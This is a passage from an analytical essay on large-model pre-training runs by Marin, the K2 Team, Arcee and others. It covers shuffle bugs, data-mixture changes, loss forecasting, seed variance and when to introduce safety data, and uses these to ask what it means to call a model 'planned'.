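Near step 190,000, the training loss also moved abruptly to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. Marin normally saw this only after a change of mixture, but nobody had changed the mixture. The cause appeared to be the shuffle. To save memory, the software computed the position of each item with the formula

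p(x) = (a · x + b) mod N

where N is the number of items in a dataset and a has no common factor with N. Every item comes up exactly once, but consecutive draws always lie a places apart. With a = 7 and N = 1,000,000, for example, 8,192 draws in a row come from a stretch of 57,344 neighbouring items, less than 6% of the dataset. If neighbouring items resemble each other, the model reads one kind of text for a while and then another. The proportions between datasets stay constant throughout, so a check of the mixture would find nothing wrong.

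Marin returned to step 160,000 and trained a second version, Mantis, with the same learning-rate schedule. Mantis used a new shuffle, a Feistel network, which splits each position's binary form into halves and scrambles them over several rounds, so neighbouring positions end up far apart. Marin also replaced the Dolmino mathematics with the MegaMath collection and added educational Python code at about step 174,000. Going back discarded 1.07 trillion tokens of training, more than twice as much as the deepest rollback in any K2-Horizon run.

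| Test | Bison (%) | Mantis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| WSC (resolving pronouns) | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

The higher GSM8K score has at least three possible causes. Mantis's training data no longer included the leaked questions, was better shuffled, and contained much more mathematics. Sources devoted to mathematics made up about 5.4% of Bison's mixture and 14.9% of Mantis's initial mixture. The gain on HumanEval could come from the Python code, the shuffle, or MegaMath, parts of which contain code. Marin reports that the loss improved on all held-out text, not only code, which is consistent with a benefit from the shuffle, but all these changes were present in the same run.

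To separate them, Marin would have to repeat Mantis with one change missing each time. Runs without the new shuffle and without the new mathematics would take 32,000 steps each, and a run without the Python code could branch off at step 174,000 and take 18,000. Together that is

82,000 steps × 33.55 million tokens ≈ 2.75 trillion tokens,

or 43% of all the training that went into the finished model. Even these runs would not reveal how the changes affect each other.

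After Bison showed weak results in mathematics, Marin added more mathematics data, and the scores rose. Marin used GSM8K both to diagnose the problem and to show the improvement. That is sensible engineering, but some of the gain may be specific to the kind of questions that prompted the change. A test that Marin had not looked at before choosing the new data would give a fairer estimate of how much the model's mathematics improved.

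### Whether adapting the mixture pays

One argument for changing a mixture during training is that a model's needs change as it learns. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, tested this idea for mid-training. Their method finds a good mixture without a full trial run for each candidate:

1. It trains a separate copy of the model for a short time on each kind of text, such as mathematics, code, instructions and web text.
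2. It averages the weights of these copies in many different proportions.
3. It tests the averaged models and fits a formula that predicts scores from the proportions.
4. It uses the best proportions as the data mixture.

Averaging works as a substitute because small training steps roughly add up. If λₖ is the share of text k and gₖ its gradient at the start, T steps of training on the mixture move the weights by about

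−ηT · (λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …)

and averaging the separately trained copies with the same shares gives the same sum. The two differ only in smaller terms, which grow with longer training. When Wang and colleagues trained models on twelve mixtures in full, the method had ranked them almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

They then repeated the search halfway through a mid-training run. The new mixture was nearly the same as the old one, and switching to it made a negligible difference to performance. They conclude that the best mixture is a stable property of the mid-training task, so one search at the start is enough.

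The result is persuasive for the narrow situation they tested. They adjusted the mixture once, in mid-training, and the stock of text stayed the same. Small differences between good mixtures may also be hard to detect. In their main comparison, three carefully chosen mixtures had average scores of 57.9%, 58.1% and 58.4%. The choice among those three made little difference, but all of them clearly beat sampling each kind of text in proportion to its size, which averaged 54.2%.

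The K2 Team's experiments suggest that adapting the mixture to current scores can be harmful. The team compared a mixture rich in web text with one rich in instruction-style text. In models with 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-rich mixture had the higher average score, 40.5% against 36.6%. The team also trained 33 smaller models on each mixture and used their losses to predict scores for a model with 31 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. At that size, the web-rich mixture was predicted to score higher, 57.4% against 55.1%. The explanation in *K2-Horizon* is that instruction-style text helps quickly but its benefit soon levels off, whereas web text should help more in larger models.

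The team followed the forecast, which extends about 340 times beyond the longest run it is based on, and did not train the rejected mixtures at full size. If the forecast is right, a team that switches to whichever text raises its scores now may choose text that loses its advantage by the end of training. Inria's smallest model improved sharply early on and then stalled for a long time, which fits this pattern, although Godey and colleagues think the model may simply have reached the limit of its size.

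None of this counts against Marin's first two changes of mixture or the K2 Team's use of text that did not exist in final form at launch. Wang and colleagues tested whether the best proportions of the same sources change during training, but these teams had different sources to choose from as their runs went on. Marin's changes had little to do with the model's needs. DCLM was running low after 3.78 trillion tokens, and if Marin had kept its original mixture until the end of Phoenix, at 11.1 trillion, the model would have trained on the same web text roughly three times.

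Teams also commonly switch mixtures to save the best text for the end, as Arcee did across its three phases. They can write down such a sequence before launch and still leave room for a dataset that arrives late.

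## What it can mean to say that a model was planned

Arcee added its document buffer in the middle of training Trinity Large, although nothing had gone wrong. Whether the addition makes the finished model less planned depends on what planning requires. A simple argument holds that any such model is unplanned:

1. A model is planned only if its developers specified the procedure that made it before training began.
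2. Developers who change a run while it is under way carry out a different procedure from the one they specified.
3. A model that comes out of such a run is therefore unplanned.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but neither premise holds in general. If both did, the conclusion would apply to Trinity Large, OPT-175B, the largest K2-Horizon model and Marin's models with 8 and 32 billion weights.

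### Does a changed run depart from its procedure?

A procedure can be more than a list of values. Marin's recipe for its Delphi models, a series built to study how the loss depends on computing, contains formulas in place of some fixed numbers. One of them multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. The largest Delphi model, according to Marin, trained on 628 billion tokens, so the factor is

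(2.5 / 628)^0.3 ≈ 0.19.

The recipe determined that number once Marin had settled the length of the run, so nobody had to choose it. A contingency rule works the same way, except that its input becomes available only during training. When the K2-Horizon monitor sent its run back to the latest checkpoint after a long spike, it followed the procedure the K2 Team had specified. Premise 2 is false for changes like this, but it is true of Marin's switch to QK-Norm and of the engineers' decision to go back to step 196,000, which the monitor's rule would not have selected.

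The answer also depends on how much detail the description of the procedure includes. Marin started its 8-billion-weight model without knowing the best recipe and "planned to adapt along the way". It later enlarged the batch, lengthened the cycles of its learning-rate schedule and replaced an outdated setting for how the network encodes the position of each token. No change could have violated a plan this loose, so if it counts as a procedure, every possible run follows it.

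At the other extreme, a specification that included the order in which processors add numbers would rule out almost every large run, even those that nobody changed partway through. A more useful standard covers the choices that change what the model learns by more than rounding error does. By that standard, premise 2 is true of both Marin models, and of Trinity Large from the moment Arcee added its buffer.

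### Does planning a model require a complete procedure?

A good argument supports Premise 1. An architect draws a house before anyone builds it, but developers can't describe in advance the billions of weights they want in a model. They can specify only a process that produces the weights, so changing that process seems to leave nothing that they planned.

This overlooks the properties of a model that developers can choose without knowing its weights. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes Marin's goals for its largest model, which has 535 billion weights. Marin wanted the best model that 768 GPUs could produce by December 2026, and wanted it to train predictably and serve as a base for later work on post-training. The team allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve.

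Every week before launch, the team asked whether spending another week on faster software would produce a better model than starting immediately. The answer depended partly on how much the team could speed up the run after launch. So the plan included changes that the team expected to make but couldn't yet describe in detail. Such changes alter the procedure, but they can bring the result closer to what the team intended.

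But an unchanged procedure doesn't guarantee a planned model. Before Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training, it had followed its faulty code exactly and got a weaker model than it intended. Premise 1 equates planning a procedure with planning a model, but in this case Hugging Face had planned the procedure and not the model it produced.

### Four meanings of "planned"

Someone who calls a model planned may mean any of the following:

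- **Fixed settings:** the team set every value, dataset and line of code before launch and kept to them.
- **Rules:** every change during the run followed a contingency rule in the run plan.
- **Forecast:** the team predicted the result before launch, and the result fell within a stated error.
- **Authority:** someone entitled to make each change authorised and recorded it.

Fixed settings do not guarantee that every change to a run followed a rule and had approval, because engineers can also steer a run by choosing which checkpoint to resume from. Only a run without changes of any kind meets both conditions trivially. Four imaginary runs show that these meanings of "planned" are independent.

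In the first run, the team never changes a setting but makes no forecast. After a spike, an engineer picks an old checkpoint by instinct, without permission, and resumes from there. The run meets only the condition that settings stay fixed.

Another team's run plan contains a rule that halves the learning rate after every long loss spike, and a program applies it three times. The engineer who wrote the rule had no authority to do so, nobody records the cuts, and nobody has forecast the loss. This run is planned only in the sense that its changes follow a rule.

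In another case, engineers improvise changes without rules, permission or notes, but the final loss still lands in the range that the team announced before launch, so only the forecast condition is met. In the last case, the head of a project improvises every change, takes responsibility for it and explains it in a log, but no rule called for it and there is no forecast to check it against, so only the authority condition is met.

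Each run satisfies a different one of the four conditions and fails the other three, so no condition entails another. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that a model was planned unless they know which condition the developer means.

### Changes that follow a rule

Medicine has a well-developed practice of deciding in advance how to change course. In an adaptive clinical trial, investigators examine results while the trial is under way and may then stop early, drop a dose or recruit more patients. The US Food and Drug Administration, in *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from patients in the trial. It recommends that the organisation running the trial specify beforehand how often it will examine the results, what it may change and which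 algorithm it will use to decide. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, also limits the term to prospectively planned modifications in E20, a draft guideline it released for comment in 2025.

The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose a drug has no effect and investigators use the common 5% threshold for statistical significance. If they test once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they test after each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. A planned design can bring the overall chance back to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five tests.

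Investigators can make this correction only because they know how many times they will look at the data and what they will do each time. If they decide as they go, nobody can calculate how often a useless drug would have passed.

In its guidance, the FDA separately discusses unforeseen changes that investigators make because of information from outside the trial, such as the results of another study. These changes are less worrying if the people who decide on them have not seen how the treatments compare so far. Some changes to training runs resemble this case. For example, Marin replaced the web text for its 8-billion-weight model because the supply was running low. By contrast, Inria's team responded to many of the same tests it later used to judge its models.

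A clinical trial is meant to provide evidence about a drug, and an improvised change can damage that evidence, whereas a training run produces a model that anyone can test afterwards. If the test uses questions that played no part in the training, improvisation during the run doesn't invalidate it. Improvisation does weaken claims about the run itself, such as the claim that a particular change ended the loss spikes, and it makes scores less reliable on tests that guided the developers.

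Regulators' distrust of improvised changes therefore applies more to developers' claims about their methods than to the finished model. A team has less reason to commit to a plan in advance if it only wants a good model than if it also wants to show why the model is good.

A contingency rule for a training run needs a measurement, a threshold and a response. The K2-Horizon monitor had all three for returning to the latest checkpoint, but the K2 Team left decisions about deeper rollbacks to engineers. The team could have extended the rule, for example to go back 4,000 steps after three failed attempts from the same checkpoint. This would have avoided most of the forty or so resumes from step 200,500. But a rule written before anyone had seen that kind of failure might have discarded far more training than necessary in other cases.

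### Forecasting the result

A forecast commits a team to an outcome and can leave the procedure open. Marin used the Delphi models to test how far ahead it could predict the loss. The method has four steps:

1. Marin sets several computing budgets, starting from 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.
2. At each budget, it trains models of different sizes. A larger model gets through fewer tokens for the same amount of computing, so an intermediate size gives the lowest loss.
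3. It fits a curve to the lowest losses at the different budgets.
4. It extends the curve to a much larger budget and publishes the predicted loss before training a model there.

The largest Delphi run trained a model with 25 billion weights using 10²³ operations. Marin reports that its forecast of the final loss was accurate to within 0.2% and used 1/300 as much computing as the run.

Marin later forecast the results of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a run with 129 billion weights. Hall (2026), who founded Marin with Liang, reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the result was within 1% of the forecast, or between about 2.23 and 2.27. According to Dial, Marin's forecast was equally close for Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens. Neither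 run had any loss spikes.

To judge how good these forecasts are, suppose that the loss depends on the number of operations C as follows:

L(C) = 1.752 + 0.5 · (C / 10²³)^−0.15

These constants are only illustrative, but they give a loss of 2.252 at 10²³ operations and a realistic rate of improvement. With 300 times less computing, the loss would be about 2.93, so the improvement to be forecast is 0.68. An error of 1% of the loss is about 3% of that improvement. Someone who assumed the larger model would do no better than the small ones would overestimate its loss by 30%.

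By the same formula, lowering the loss by 1% would take about 36% more computing, because returns diminish so quickly. A mistake that wasted a quarter of the run's computing would raise the loss by only about 1%. A run could therefore suffer such a mistake, or benefit from an equally large improvement, and still match the forecast to within about 1%. An error of 0.2% corresponds to only about 6% more computing, so the Delphi result meets a considerably stricter standard.

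Marin's percentages measure how far the result was from the forecast. A team can make the test stricter by also announcing a margin of error before launch, because it then states in advance what would count as a failure. Marin documents its largest run, including the predicted loss, in a public, dated record on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can check that the forecast came before the result.

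**A forecast that allows for changes.** Marin's engineers work for Open Athena, a non-profit that supports academic research on AI. Its *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) uses runs 300 times smaller to forecast the largest model's performance on Paloma, a collection of texts for measuring a language model's loss. Open Athena described the forecast as a lower bound on performance because the team would continue to improve the model during training.

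Treating the forecast as a lower bound is a sensible way to allow for later changes, but it makes the forecast less informative. The bound would still hold if the model turned out far better than predicted, even though that would suggest the team had not known what it would get. A predicted range would also allow for improvements, but it would fail if they were much larger than expected.

A run can turn out well even if the forecast for it was inaccurate. In early September, Open Athena expected pre-training to finish on 1 December. Dial reports that it finished on 5 November. Finishing 26 days early was welcome for a project with a December deadline, but 26 days is a large error in a forecast for a run of about three months.

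Dial's plot of the training loss marks five changes: a new method of exchanging data between GPUs, an update to the data mixture, a second phase of the mixture and two increases in the length of the training passages. The labels don't show which of these Marin had scheduled before launch. Because a change of mixture shifts the training loss by itself, a forecast for such a run needs a fixed set of texts, such as Paloma.

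**Prediction and choice.** Predicting something accurately doesn't make it planned. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second, but they don't plan it. Developers, unlike astronomers, can choose not to start the process they are predicting. If they know what a run will produce and launch it for that reason, they have chosen the result as well as predicted it.

A model can also be planned in the sense that its developers had a goal for it. Marin set out to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model, and Hall reports that its 8-billion-weight model equalled or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests. The team met its goal, but having a goal doesn't show that the team knew beforehand that its method would succeed.

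### What a loss forecast leaves out

Hall writes that Marin's methods let the team "know almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before launch. Marin's record largely supports this for the average loss, but models with the same average loss can behave very differently.

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text are answers to arithmetic problems. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from about 14% to 61%. The average loss over the whole text falls by only

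0.01 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.015

or 0.7% of 2.252. A forecast that is accurate to within 1% can't tell a model that usually gets these answers right from one that usually gets them wrong.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how averaging the loss over many tokens hides changes in the individual losses. It therefore predicts a model's later test scores from the losses on separate tokens and the model's test scores so far. This method forecasts scores better than the average loss does because it keeps information that averaging discards.

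Others predict test scores from the amount of computing. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, which challenges the common view that such predictions are unreliable. Their result applies when the number of training tokens per weight stays fixed. A team that decides during a run to train for longer changes that ratio, so it can't simply rely on a curve fitted at the old ratio.

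Marin forecasts the Delphi models' test scores in two steps. Below about 10²¹ operations, the models' scores on some tests stay close to chance even as the models improve. Marin therefore first predicts a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A second curve, fitted to a separate group of models, then converts that quantity into a score.

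The conversion assumes that probability and score are related in the same way in the new model as in the others. A late change of data could alter that relationship. Marin 32B had learned leaked answers in an unusual format and scored badly on the same questions in the standard format. A score forecast based on how well the model predicted the leaked version would have been far too high.

Test scores also cover only part of a model's behaviour. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares 255 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. During pre-training, risks linked to the models' capabilities and influence increased, while adversarial risks did not. A single loss curve can't show such differences, so each kind of behaviour has to be measured and forecast separately.

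The Delphi models were only pre-trained, not trained to follow instructions or behave safely. Even a perfect forecast of their behaviour would not be enough to predict how an assistant built from them behaves, because post-training changes that behaviour. A forecast of the pre-training loss is evidence of how well the team understands one stage of development.

### Authorised and recorded changes

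A complete record of a change does not by itself show that anyone approved it. According to the Google Open Source Blog, Marin's software logged the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements for every step in developing its 32-billion-weight model. Such a log should show that the filter on updates was off for about 6,000 steps, although nobody had meant to switch it off.

A change can also be authorised without being recorded, as when a small team agrees on it in conversation and writes nothing down. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the change was deliberate or accidental.

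Marin 32B also raises the question of who was entitled to approve a change. Hall recalls that the team "yolo'd the hypers" (guessed the training settings) and launched the run when it had only one full-time employee. On most days, the person who noticed a problem also had to choose the remedy and approve it. Nothing suggests that he exceeded his authority, but approving his own remedy was not an independent check.

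By the time Marin was preparing the 535-billion-weight run, it had ten full-time employees, and Hall names the people responsible for each part of the preparation. Larry Dial led the work on the architecture and the final specification, and Will Held ran the experiments that determined the data mixture. A reader can tell from this who shaped the run at launch, but not who approved each later change.

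Of the four conditions, authority is the least connected to planning, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen anything. A project leader can approve an idea within minutes of first hearing it. "Deliberate" describes such a change better than "planned". Distinguishing deliberate changes from accidents still matters, because only a deliberate change has an identifiable person who can explain the reasons for it.

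### Plans as guides and the problem of hindsight

Two books from 1987 support a looser idea of planning than the argument at the start assumes. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes someone preparing to canoe down a series of rapids. The canoeist may study the river and choose a route, but once in the water has to respond to currents and rocks. The plan helps by putting the canoeist in the best position to respond skillfully. It does not control each stroke, and departing from it does not show that the plan failed.

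The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* explains what a partial plan accomplishes. People have limited time to think, so they settle the main points early and work out the details later. Once they have a plan, they need to find ways to carry it out, and they set aside options that conflict with it. They also don't reconsider it every time they learn something new. Without this stability, a plan wouldn't save them any thinking, and others couldn't rely on it.

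Marin's preparations for its largest run fit this description well. Dial explains that two earlier runs had trained without spikes, so a design that differed substantially from theirs needed a larger advantage to justify the risk. The deadline ruled out other designs. These commitments narrowed the choices without settling every detail. On Bratman's account, even Marin's 8-billion-weight model was planned to a degree, because the aim of matching Llama stayed the same while the data, the schedule and the hardware changed.

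In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a danger in this flexibility, which is that researchers may carry out only one analysis but choose it after seeing the data. In one of their examples, a study asks whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it concerns health care or the military. The expected effect might appear only among men or only among women, and the researchers could find a reason for either result. Whichever test they report seems to follow from their original idea, but the idea had many chances to succeed, so the usual calculation of significance no longer applies.

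Engineers who steer a run by its results are in a similar position. If a model does badly in mathematics, they add mathematical text. If it had done badly in programming, they would have added code. Suppose that a change has no effect at all and that the team measures 19 independent tests. The chance that at least one of them improves by an amount that luck produces only 5% of the time is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%.

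This matters whenever the results influence which score the team presents as evidence that the change worked, even if the team doesn't search through all 19.

Suchman and Bratman give engineers a good answer to part of this criticism. Nobody can write a rule for every problem in advance. Marin had evidence from trial runs that its 32-billion-weight model did not need QK-Norm. If it had committed to keeping the network it launched with, it would have had to abandon the run or keep trying repairs that failed. Gelman and Loken would probably not object, because they don't ask researchers to plan every analysis beforehand, and say they could not have done so for many of their own projects. They criticise treating a choice made after the results as if it had been made before them.

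Their criticism exposes a weakness in the looser idea of planning, which is that a flexible enough plan can be made to fit any outcome in hindsight. Suchman recognised this too, and argued that people's later accounts of their actions leave out much of the improvisation. For example, Marin divided the training run of its 8-billion-weight model into five named phases only in retrospect, but someone who saw just the list might take it for a carefully designed curriculum.

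Both views can be right if one separates making a model from making claims about it. Engineers can choose their methods during the run and still commit to checks that could prove them wrong. They can publish a forecast for a fixed set of texts, set aside a test they won't look at during the run, or write down before each change what result would make them reverse it.

### Five runs compared

The Delphi run comes closest to the stricter meanings of "planned", which is unsurprising because Marin designed it to test forecasts. It was also fairly short, at 628 billion tokens compared with 17 trillion for Trinity Large. In the other four runs, developers had to deal with new data, changing hardware, faults or ideas that arrived late. In the table, "not disclosed" means that the published record is inconclusive, so the developer may still have had a private forecast or approval process.

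| Run | Fixed settings | Changes followed rules | Result forecast | Changes authorised and recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 25 billion weights | A recipe set them; no changes reported | Not disclosed | Yes, loss within 0.2% | Not disclosed |
| Marin 8B | No | No, Marin reacted to events | Not disclosed; the goal was to match Llama 3.1 8B | Recorded; approval not disclosed |
| Marin 32B | No | No, Marin improvised its repairs | Not disclosed | Recorded; approval not disclosed, and at least one change was accidental |
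| Trinity Large | No, Arcee added a buffer | In part; the data phases followed a schedule, the buffer did not | Not disclosed | Buffer recorded; approval not disclosed |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | No, the data mixture changed | In part; a monitor handled some returns to a checkpoint, engineers others | Not disclosed | Rollbacks recorded; approval not disclosed |

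## Whether the route leaves a mark on the finished model

People who use a model may not care whether its developers followed a plan, because anyone can test the finished model directly.

### Two routes to the same weights

Suppose two teams train models whose weights are identical to the last bit. Team A wrote its plan before launch and changed nothing. Team B lowered the learning rate after a loss spike, switched the data mixture twice and went back to earlier checkpoints whenever its engineers thought it wise. On the same software, the two models assign the same probabilities to every possible passage, so no test can distinguish them. To this extent the view is right, since a training history affects a model's behaviour only through the weights.

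The histories still affect how much someone can infer from a test, because they are evidence about the weights. Suppose both models score 70% in mathematics. Team A never looked at the test during its run, while Team B added mathematical text whenever the score was disappointing. A person who knows only Team B's model has reason to suspect that its skill is narrower than the score suggests. If that person then learns that Team A's model has the same weights, the suspicion should shrink, because Team A's cleaner test result applies to both models and is better evidence than Team B's history.

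Better evidence is hard to get, because direct tests cover so little. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so testers can only take samples. If a model fails on a share f of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in n random ones is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn)

which drops to 5% when fn is about 3. A clean result on 3,000 prompts therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.1%. At that rate, a model that answers ten million prompts a day would fail 10,000 times a day. The limit also holds only for the kind of prompts that the testers sampled. A record of the run can suggest where else to look. Someone who knew that Marin 32B had trained on leaked answers in an unusual format, for example, would test it in both formats.

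The two histories also support different predictions about the next model. Team A can apply its plan to a network ten times the size, with one success to suggest that it works. Team B can't reuse its changes, because a larger network would have loss spikes at other steps, so its success is evidence of its engineers' judgement more than of a recipe. One success is weak evidence in either case, since with another random seed Team A's plan might have failed where Team B's engineers would have coped.

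The two teams may also differ in how responsible they are for any harm the model causes, even though the weights are identical. Team A made all its decisions before training began. Team B made some of them later, when it could examine a partly trained model, so its engineers may have been able to foresee a problem that Team A could not.

### How much models differ by chance

Real runs hardly ever end in the same weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy and trained both copies on identical batches, with all other randomness removed. To see whether the copies had reached different solutions, they measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, θ and θ′. The "barrier" is the largest value of

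ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. A high barrier means that a blend of the two networks works much worse than either one. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to produce such a barrier. The sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pre-trained networks were far more stable, although further pre-training made some language models less so.

Networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions. To judge whether an intervention changed a model's behaviour, developers therefore need to know how much behaviour varies between runs that differ only in random seed.

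Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, with two exceptions, but the models often reached it through different answers. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, κ ended at about 0.5. With four equally common answers, c is 25%, so this corresponds to p = 62.5%. Two models with nearly the same score can thus disagree on more than a third of the questions. Larger models answer more questions correctly and probably disagree less.

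Three sources provide reference points for somewhat larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds of a three-billion-weight model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a test closer to a mid-run change. The test started with a model at 90% of its training and repeated the last tenth on three separate sets of data. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how scores fluctuate between checkpoints of a single run.

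| What varied | Model (weights) | Average score | Single tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 3 billion | 54.0–54.5% | Range of 1.6 points on a grammar test |
| Text in the last tenth of training | 1.6 billion | 55.5–55.7% | Ranges of up to 1.7 points |
| Choice among the last 30 checkpoints | 1 billion | Not measured here | Range of 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a science test |

The average scores of the three seeds have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The difference between two such runs therefore has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35, so a gap of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely to be chance. For runs that share the first 90% of their training, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.3 points. Both thresholds are rough because each comes from only three runs. If they hold for larger models, the 2.2-point gap between the averages of Marin 32B's two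 final stages is too large to be chance.

Replacing a tenth of the text with other text of the same kind barely changed the average. The text lost by skipping a few hundred batches in an otherwise healthy run should therefore have little effect on the average.

Single tests are less reliable. In the experiments on models with three billion weights, some models first trained on artificial sequences of brackets. Their gain on the grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a team with one run could have reported either harm or benefit.

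A team that can afford only one run can still estimate how much scores would vary between runs from how much they fluctuate between that run's last checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores fluctuated most between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary most between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. The error margin calculated from the number of questions in a test can understate this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts that margin at 3.4 points for a test with 1,000 questions, but reports that repeated fine-tuning runs varied about twice as much.

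### When the model sees the data

A switch in the data mixture changes which text a model sees and when it sees it. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) studied the timing in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They trained models on 128 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text, and introduced code at different points. They then fine-tuned each model on Python and measured its loss on Python and on general web text.

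In one comparison, a model with 160 million weights trained on a mix containing 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards. Another trained on no code until 83 billion tokens, and only on code after that.

| Route | Total code (billions of tokens) | Loss on Python | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code before fine-tuning | 0 | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code, early start | 23 | 2.134 | 5.079 |
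| 100% code, late start | 45 | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The late start gave the model almost twice as much code, but the model did worse on both kinds of text. Because this comparison changes both the share of code and the timing, Liu, Neubig and Xiong also varied the two separately, with starts between 12 and 105 billion tokens and shares between 10% and 80%. An 80% share gave the best result with an early start, but it was substantially worse than 10% with a start at 105 billion tokens, even though it meant eight times as much code.

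A larger share of code did not make up for a later start either. The loss got worse from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion. These runs trained on about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, respectively, so a shortage of code can't explain the worse loss.

The proposed explanation is that a network becomes less able to adapt as training proceeds. The learning-rate schedule may contribute, because the rate followed a cosine curve and had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. A low rate would explain why a model learns little from code added late, but it doesn't by itself explain why adding more of that code did harm. The K2 Team changed the largest K2-Horizon model's mixture at the full learning rate, after a short warm-up, so a late change may have harmed that model less. Still, the team chose the second mixture to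 bring the overall proportions back to their target, and if the order of the data matters, meeting that target may not produce the same model as using the target proportions throughout.

Each loss in this study is an average over five seeds, but the seeds vary only the fine-tuning. Repeating the pre-training as well would show how much of the gap between two routes is due to chance.

### Timing and safety

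Sam, Goyal and colleagues asked the same question about safety in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using three kinds of safety data. They rewrote some harmful web pages to explain the danger, turned others into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and marked harmful passages with a special tag. Some models received this data after training on only safe text for 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, and others trained on only safe text throughout.

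The best start depended on the method of generating text. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful prompts, and the models trained only on safe text complied most. With SafeBeam, a search that discards continuations when the model predicts that the harmful tag will come next, a start at 0% worked best. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken a model's refusals, the best start was about 20% for ordinary sampling and still 0% for SafeBeam.

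Developers who rely on a single safety test of the finished models could therefore choose the wrong safety-data schedule for some uses. The schedule also affected general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of facts, the model that received safety data from the beginning scored 12.7%, and the one that received it after 60% of training scored 5.8%.

An earlier start also means more safety data, and Sam and colleagues acknowledge this overlap as a limitation. They reply that safety did not increase steadily with the amount of data. That counts against the idea that more is always better, but a moderate amount might be best regardless of when it is introduced. To separate timing from amount, researchers would have to give several models the same amount at different times. The reported error bars come from sampling the answers five times, so they don't include variation between pre-training runs.

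### A fall in scores without a loss spike

*K2-Horizon* reports that its 3.7-billion-weight model lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and about 15 on GSM8K without a loss spike. This happened at step 20,000 of the 55,000 in the first stage of mid-training. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop. The largest model had milder drops on a reasoning test and a programming test late in mid-training, and it also recovered by the following checkpoint.

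A fall of 28 points is far larger than the fluctuations of one or two points found in smaller models. The cause is unknown. The model may have stopped giving its answers in the format the scoring program expects, or one checkpoint may have been saved or evaluated incorrectly. The quick recovery fits either explanation better than a real loss of knowledge.

The length of the fall is also uncertain. If the K2 Team evaluated every checkpoint it kept, usually one per 5,000 steps, the fall could have lasted anywhere from a few steps to almost 10,000 (about 200 billion tokens).

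A team that watched only the loss and happened to end the stage at step 20,000 would have handed on a model that did much worse on these tests than neighbouring checkpoints. A team that saw the low scores might have gone back to an earlier checkpoint or added mathematical text, and then credited that change with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

### Harm during a loss spike and harm afterwards

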